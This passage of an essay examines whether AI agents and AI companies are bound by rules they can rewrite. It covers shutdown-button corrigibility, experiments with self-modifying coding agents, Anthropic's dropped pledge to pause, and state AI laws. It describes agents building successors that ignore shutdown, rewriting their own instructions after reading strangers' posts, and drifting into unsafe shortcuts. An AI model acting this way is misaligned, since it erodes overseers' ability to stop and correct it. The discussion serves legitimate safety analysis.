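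Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside attempts to correct it. They studied the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should stop when somebody presses the button, but should not try to prevent or cause the press. It should build other agents only if they obey the button too. Otherwise, it should do its job.

One proposal is to make the agent indifferent to its shutdown button. If somebody presses it, the agent's score changes by whatever amount makes shutting down worth exactly as much as carrying on. The agent then gains nothing by trying to control whether the button is pressed, and it stops when told to, but it has no reason to make sure that its successors will.

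Suppose the agent is writing software to control building machinery. Software that obeys the shutdown button would earn it 100, and software that ignores the button would earn it 101 because it is slightly quicker to write. If somebody presses the button, machines running the first kind stop and score 0, while the others carry on and score −1,000. The adjustment then adds 100 to the first score and 1,101 to the second, so that each equals what the agent would have earned without a shutdown. The agent therefore compares 100 with 101 and writes the software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the result is the same however small the saving in time and however bad the failure to stop. They say it applies equally when the agent rewrites its own code.

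They concluded that the problem was wide open, and researchers are still working on it. Nayebi (2026) restates their five requirements and builds a new formal treatment from them.

Designers therefore want an agent that will not drop its constraints by itself but will let the right people change them, and these aims are in tension. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) addresses whether a system that revises itself preserves its authorised goals and constraints, or changes them only with human authorisation. Requiring that authorisation resembles a manner and form rule, because the agent can propose a repeal but needs somebody else's consent to complete it.

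### Systems that rewrite themselves

The theorems are about agents with explicit utility functions, which today's language models do not have. Evidence about real systems has to come from watching what they do when they can edit themselves.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own software. It started with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system chose an agent from its archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. That agent read its own test logs, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its own code. The system tested the new version and kept it if it could still edit code.

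After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents' changes to themselves included adding finer editing tools and making several attempts at a task, then picking the best. Progress soon slowed when the experimenters stopped the agent that wrote the changes from being changed itself, so the gains partly depended on the system improving its ability to improve itself.

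But the agents could not change their underlying language model or the procedure for choosing which agents to develop. Zhang and colleagues imagine later versions that rewrite their own training scripts and so train a new model, but they did not try this because it would need too much computing power. They also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every version. The agents resembled the legislature of New South Wales, which could change a great deal but was subject to the Parliament at Westminster.

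The experimenters found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they warn that if the tests do not measure safety, the process may make unsafe behaviour worse from one generation to the next. They suggest giving such systems safety principles from the start, though they admit that it would be hard to give the system a reason to keep them. One idea they mention is a part that the system cannot modify and that can halt the rest.

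The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can modify its own procedure for making modifications. With an agent of this kind, safeguards that depended on the old procedure need checking again after each revision.

*Ouroboros* (2026) presents a coding agent that may rewrite its code, its prompts and its description of itself, but may not delete the core principles of its written constitution. Several models review each change before it takes effect. An operator can always stop every process at once, and the constitution forbids any code, prompt or "constitutional argument" from delaying this. Frederik III of Denmark similarly wrote a law that forbade its own repeal, and it lasted until nobody was both willing and able to enforce it. The ban on deleting the agent's core principles is more likely to last if the emergency stop works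 without the agent's cooperation and the agent cannot rewrite the software that guards those principles.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenClaw agents, which could edit their own instructions in SOUL files, read posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents running on weaker models left their files unchanged, while those running on more advanced models, especially MiniMax-M2.1, often rewrote theirs in response to the posts. Agents were much more likely to leave the file unchanged when its initial version strongly emphasized safety.

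This last finding is roughly what Omohundro's argument predicts, since the contents of the file affected whether the agent changed it, but it supports the argument only loosely. A cautious file may make an agent reluctant to edit anything, including rules its owner would like it to update. And the agents with weaker starting files changed them after reading strangers' posts, which looks more like the arsonist succeeding in changing the book lover's values.

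*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before anything else. When directed to pursue happiness, GPT-5.1 wrote itself a growing list of permissions, such as permission to stop without second-guessing. In one of its final prompts, it wrote that its constraints "exist for good reasons" and that it was allowed to relax into them. This resembles the emperor's declaration in 429 that he was bound by the laws. Both declarations are weak evidence of how the model or the emperor would behave when a constraint interfered with their goals.

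A rule can also lose its effect without being repealed or rewritten. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested agents that store lessons from past tasks and use them in later ones. As the lessons accumulated, some agents became less safe, and some began to take shortcuts that had coincided with past successes. In one experiment, the agent's safety was stable until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. The paper suggests that particular incidents in an agent's experience can trigger such a collapse, which would make it hard to predict.

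### Operators and obligations

In all these experiments, people could stop the agent, restore an earlier version or discard it. The first premise of the repeal argument is therefore false of these agents, because an operator can restore any rule they delete. The no-superior argument does not apply either, because the operator gives the orders. An inattentive operator may let an agent act for months as if it had no superior, but this does not make the agent sovereign, just as a king's neglect does not make his viceroy sovereign.

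Being able to change a text is also different from having the authority to change the rule. A clerk who crosses out a parking bylaw in the council's register has not repealed it, and he still breaks it if he parks in the forbidden street. An AI agent that deletes an instruction its owner wrote is in the same position, unless the owner has given it permission to revise its instructions. Hobbes's argument is about someone who has the right to repeal the law, and being able to edit a file does not give an agent that right.

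If the owner has given the agent permission to revise the rule, it still applies until the agent does so, just as a lawmaker is bound until released. But the owner may find it very hard to tell a revision from a breach, since the agent can delete the rule a moment before it acts. She can make the difference visible by having the software log every change and delay it for a day, which serves the same purpose as the heralds and the thirty days' wait.

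Goal preservation, where it works, makes an agent disposed to comply, which is different from being obliged to. The agent with the penalty of 1,000 complies because 10 is more than −985, and anyone who knows the numbers can predict what it will do. If the penalty had been for keeping the rule, the same calculation would have made the agent reliably break it.

The difference matters most when the disposition fails. Suppose an owner tells her agent never to delete her files without asking, and after sixty rounds of accumulated lessons it does so. The agent is no longer disposed to follow the instruction, but the instruction still stands and the agent has violated it. She has a fair complaint, but the software cannot compensate her for the lost files, so she will have to take her complaint to whoever set up the agent, or to the company that trained the model and wrote its rules, and that company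 can usually rewrite them.

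## Are AI developers bound by the specifications they publish?

AI companies publish two kinds of rules. A model specification describes how a company's models should behave, and the company trains its models to follow it. A safety framework describes what the company itself will do as its models become more dangerous, such as tightening security or stopping training. Only the company can break its safety framework, whereas a chatbot may depart from its specification, for example by flattering a user.

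The company writes both documents and can rewrite them, so by Hobbes's repeal argument neither binds it. But a company, unlike a sovereign, is subject to courts and legislatures, and some legislatures have begun to require developers to follow the rules they publish.

### What a specification promises

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The Spec ranks the instructions a model may receive, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. The first version also had rules outside this ranking. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* points out that the revision of February 2025 put every rule inside it, so OpenAI, which holds the top level, can change all the others. OpenAI announced with the revision that the Spec would "continue to evolve".

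Anthropic calls its specification a constitution and wrote it mainly for its model, Claude, to read. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. Employees who draft training guidelines are therefore expected to follow the constitution, but Anthropic can change it. Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, say that several Claude models contributed to the text, though the company decides what it contains.

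The constitution also doesn't cover every model Anthropic makes. Some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it, so a customer who buys one cannot assume that the constitution describes that model.

Few sentences in either document commit the company to anything. Anthropic promises to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, for instance in the system cards it publishes with new models. OpenAI promises further transparency when it adapts its models' behaviour in significant ways. Anthropic would therefore break its promise if it found a pattern of deception in Claude and did not disclose it, but not simply because Claude deceived a user.

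How closely models follow these documents is a separate matter, and researchers have started to measure it. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, built a program that splits a specification into single statements of desired behaviour and writes prompts to test a model on each one. Another model from the same developer then judges whether the answers comply. They tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent across the developers.

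Using the developer's own judge makes it harder for the company to complain that an outsider misread its rules. But the judge may misread a rule in the same way as the tested model, so a high score could reflect their shared error. Because the program writes its prompts to test particular rules, the scores don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter a violation.

Sometimes a specification is unclear. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), researchers gave a judging model the entire OpenAI Model Spec with a question and an answer. The model could mark the answer compliant, non-compliant or, where the Spec did not settle the case, ambiguous. A company can hardly break a rule when nobody can tell what the rule requires, and safety frameworks have the same problem.

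### Anthropic's pledge to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, and eleven others had followed by early 2026. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

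In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped this pledge when it took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide recommendations.

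| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic will pause or delay | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities | When a model needs safeguards that are not in place, if interim measures are not enough | For its most capable models, if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards it has not matched |
| Exception | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | No separate exception |
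| When the public learns of a change | Before it takes effect | Before it takes effect | On or before the day it takes effect |

Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

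Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. Its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the highest security standard might be impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

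These are serious reasons, though Anthropic had anticipated the first of them in its 2023 policy. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it explained in a footnote, it should not consider rivals' models when deciding how dangerous its own were, because the danger of other models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. In 2026 the company still worried about such a race but no longer thought that a pause on its own would prevent one.

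Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to accept it. They object that a pause would have shown the public that the company considered the danger serious, and that a Risk Report in which the company admits high risk but defends the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding Risk Reports. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think openly weakening the promise is better than keeping one the company would have broken.

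### Was the pledge a law or a promise?

In Bodin's terms, a policy that its author may rewrite resembles a king's edict, and a promise that somebody else may rely on resembles a contract. The form of the pledge suggests an edict. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could propose changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body set up to hold the company to its mission. Nobody else had to consent. According to TIME's report, as relayed by Slashdot, the chief executive and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously.

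On the available evidence, Anthropic repealed the pledge rather than breaching it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was tying itself to the mast.

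Anthropic's conduct suggests that the pledge did bind the company, though a defender of Hobbes would conclude that it never did. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several places where it had fallen short, including a set of safety tests that was three days late. The new version of the policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, but the company still recorded the late tests as a failure under the old rule.

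Anthropic says the pledge also affected what it built, because it developed better filters for dangerous questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons to meet its own standard. The company had commercial reasons to build such filters too, but if its account is even partly right, a rule it could have repealed at any board meeting changed its products.

The critics mostly complain that Anthropic broke a promise. In the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asks how much Anthropic benefited from people who had acted on its commitments. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic's employees had called it an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to.

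The reader had an interest in Anthropic keeping the pledge, as did any engineer who took a job there because of it. Bodin would have considered that interest enough to make the pledge binding. Courts usually require more, such as an agreement with something given in return, or a promise that someone reasonably relied on to their detriment.

Not everybody was misled. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, written well before the change, argued that the policy did not strictly require the company to pause and that the company was unlikely to do so. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on a pledge in a document that explained how the board could amend it.

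Anthropic repeated the pledge to the British government. But its *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting", which does not read like a contract.

A customer could ask Anthropic to put its pledge in a contract. Suppose a hospital agrees to buy Claude for five years, and its lawyers copy the 2025 pledge into the agreement. Anthropic's board could still amend the policy for everyone else, but it would need the hospital's consent to change the agreement, just as Bodin's king needed the merchants of Lyon to release him from his debt.

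The conditions in the new policy are closer to Bodin's account of a sworn law, which the king could set aside once he judged it no longer just. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals, it will delay dangerous work until it "no longer believe[s]" that it has a significant lead. Its belief might be honest and well founded, but the company making the decision would lose money by waiting.

### The law above the company

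An AI company, like a town council, has a superior that can order it to obey its own rules. The no-superior argument therefore fails for companies, and the remaining question is which of their rules the law will enforce.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a business for deceiving consumers if it shows that a claim was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered to the customer's decision. A developer that advertised a safety rule while secretly ignoring it would risk such action. Openly changing the rule would be less risky because customers would know about the change.

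Even an open change may not apply to customers who have already relied on the old rule. In 2004 the Commission brought a complaint against Gateway Learning, which sold reading kits for children. The company had promised not to rent out its customers' personal details without their consent. According to the complaint, it rented them anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new terms to details it had collected under the old ones. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned. It could change its policy for future customers, but the Commission would not let it repeal the old promise retroactively.

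This reasoning is harder to apply to a pledge to pause. Gateway held its customers' names and addresses under the old terms, but a customer who bought access to Claude in 2025 can't identify anything so definite, and the model that Anthropic might have delayed did not yet exist.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A developer chooses most of what its framework contains and can amend it, but while a rule is in the framework, breaking it violates a statute that the developer cannot repeal. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The Act also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages these risks.

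Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not be the framework that legally binds it, though. The company says it meets the requirements of California and other governments through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaching the voluntary policy might therefore break no statute, unless the company had also said something false about it. The compliance document is a better starting point for finding out what Anthropic legally has to do, but it has attracted much less attention.

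In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. The dispute is over what OpenAI meant by its own wording. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the company's own officers resolved unintended ambiguities of this kind, but under SB 53 a judge might have to resolve them.

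New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states' fines are small for a company that spends billions on computing, and the publicity of a lawsuit might concern it more.

European law depends less on what the company has promised. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice explains how they can do this, including by writing a safety framework and keeping to it. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the Act still applies to Meta. A developer that deleted its framework would also still have the duties in the Act. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

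In September 2026, six American technology companies signed a White House accord in which they agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, with no statute behind it, and no court can enforce it. Austin would have called it positive morality rather than law. It may still have some legal effect, because a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it could be deceiving its customers.

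### What an amendment costs

Even where no law applies, a rule can restrain a company if changing it takes time or effort. In 2025 the news site Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can retract it without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed that the company could update its policy at any time, saying it had a defined process for changes.

The process does not seem to slow the company down much. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, whereas our ruler had to wait thirty days for a repeal to take effect. Version 3.4 came into force on 8 July 2026, the fifth version in less than five months. Most of the later changes were small, and some added checks, but a procedure that allows an amendment every few weeks is not much of an obstacle to a large one.

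A company can also lower a standard shortly before having to meet it. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its next security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, a group that includes employees with lasting access to the models. It began applying the standard the same month. Anthropic called the change a minor revision, and may have had good technical reasons for it. Outsiders have difficulty judging, because a company would make the same change whether it had found a mistake in its rule or could not meet it.

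Anthropic's public revision history prevents it from repealing a rule silently. The company keeps old versions online and, for most recent changes, also posts a copy with the alterations marked. Readers noticed two unclear passages in version 3.0, and the company rewrote them in version 3.1. Anthropic had once promised to pause, but one of the new passages confirms only that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks fit.

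A history only records a change, however. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days, but the developer can act under the change before publishing it. It could amend its framework in the morning, act under the new rule that afternoon and publish its reasons four weeks later.

Outside auditors can make it harder for a company to hide a breach. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, and Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether its models are safe. Version 3.0 of the policy also requires outside experts to examine a Risk Report, but only if both the report covers a model that could greatly speed up the work of large research teams and the public version leaves out important information. Otherwise, Williams and Freund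 say, Anthropic will be evaluating itself.

Version 3.2 went further and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review and approve the company's choice of reviewers. This gives somebody other than the company's managers a say. But the board only has to consult the Trust about amendments, so it could remove these powers without the Trust's agreement. South Africa's voting rule failed in a similar way, because the government it restrained could change who sat in the Senate.

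An auditor also judges the company by the rules in force at the time. If Anthropic had released a dangerous model without the promised safeguards while its pledge was in force, an auditor could have reported a breach. After Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, the auditor would have had to report that the same release followed the company's policy.

A waiting period would do more to bind a developer, especially if the amended rule applied only to models whose training began after the wait. A company with a finished model and inadequate safeguards would gain nothing by rewriting its framework, since the old rule would still cover that model. It would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. No company is likely to accept this alone, because its rivals could release models in the meantime, but a legislature could impose the wait on all the developers it governs.
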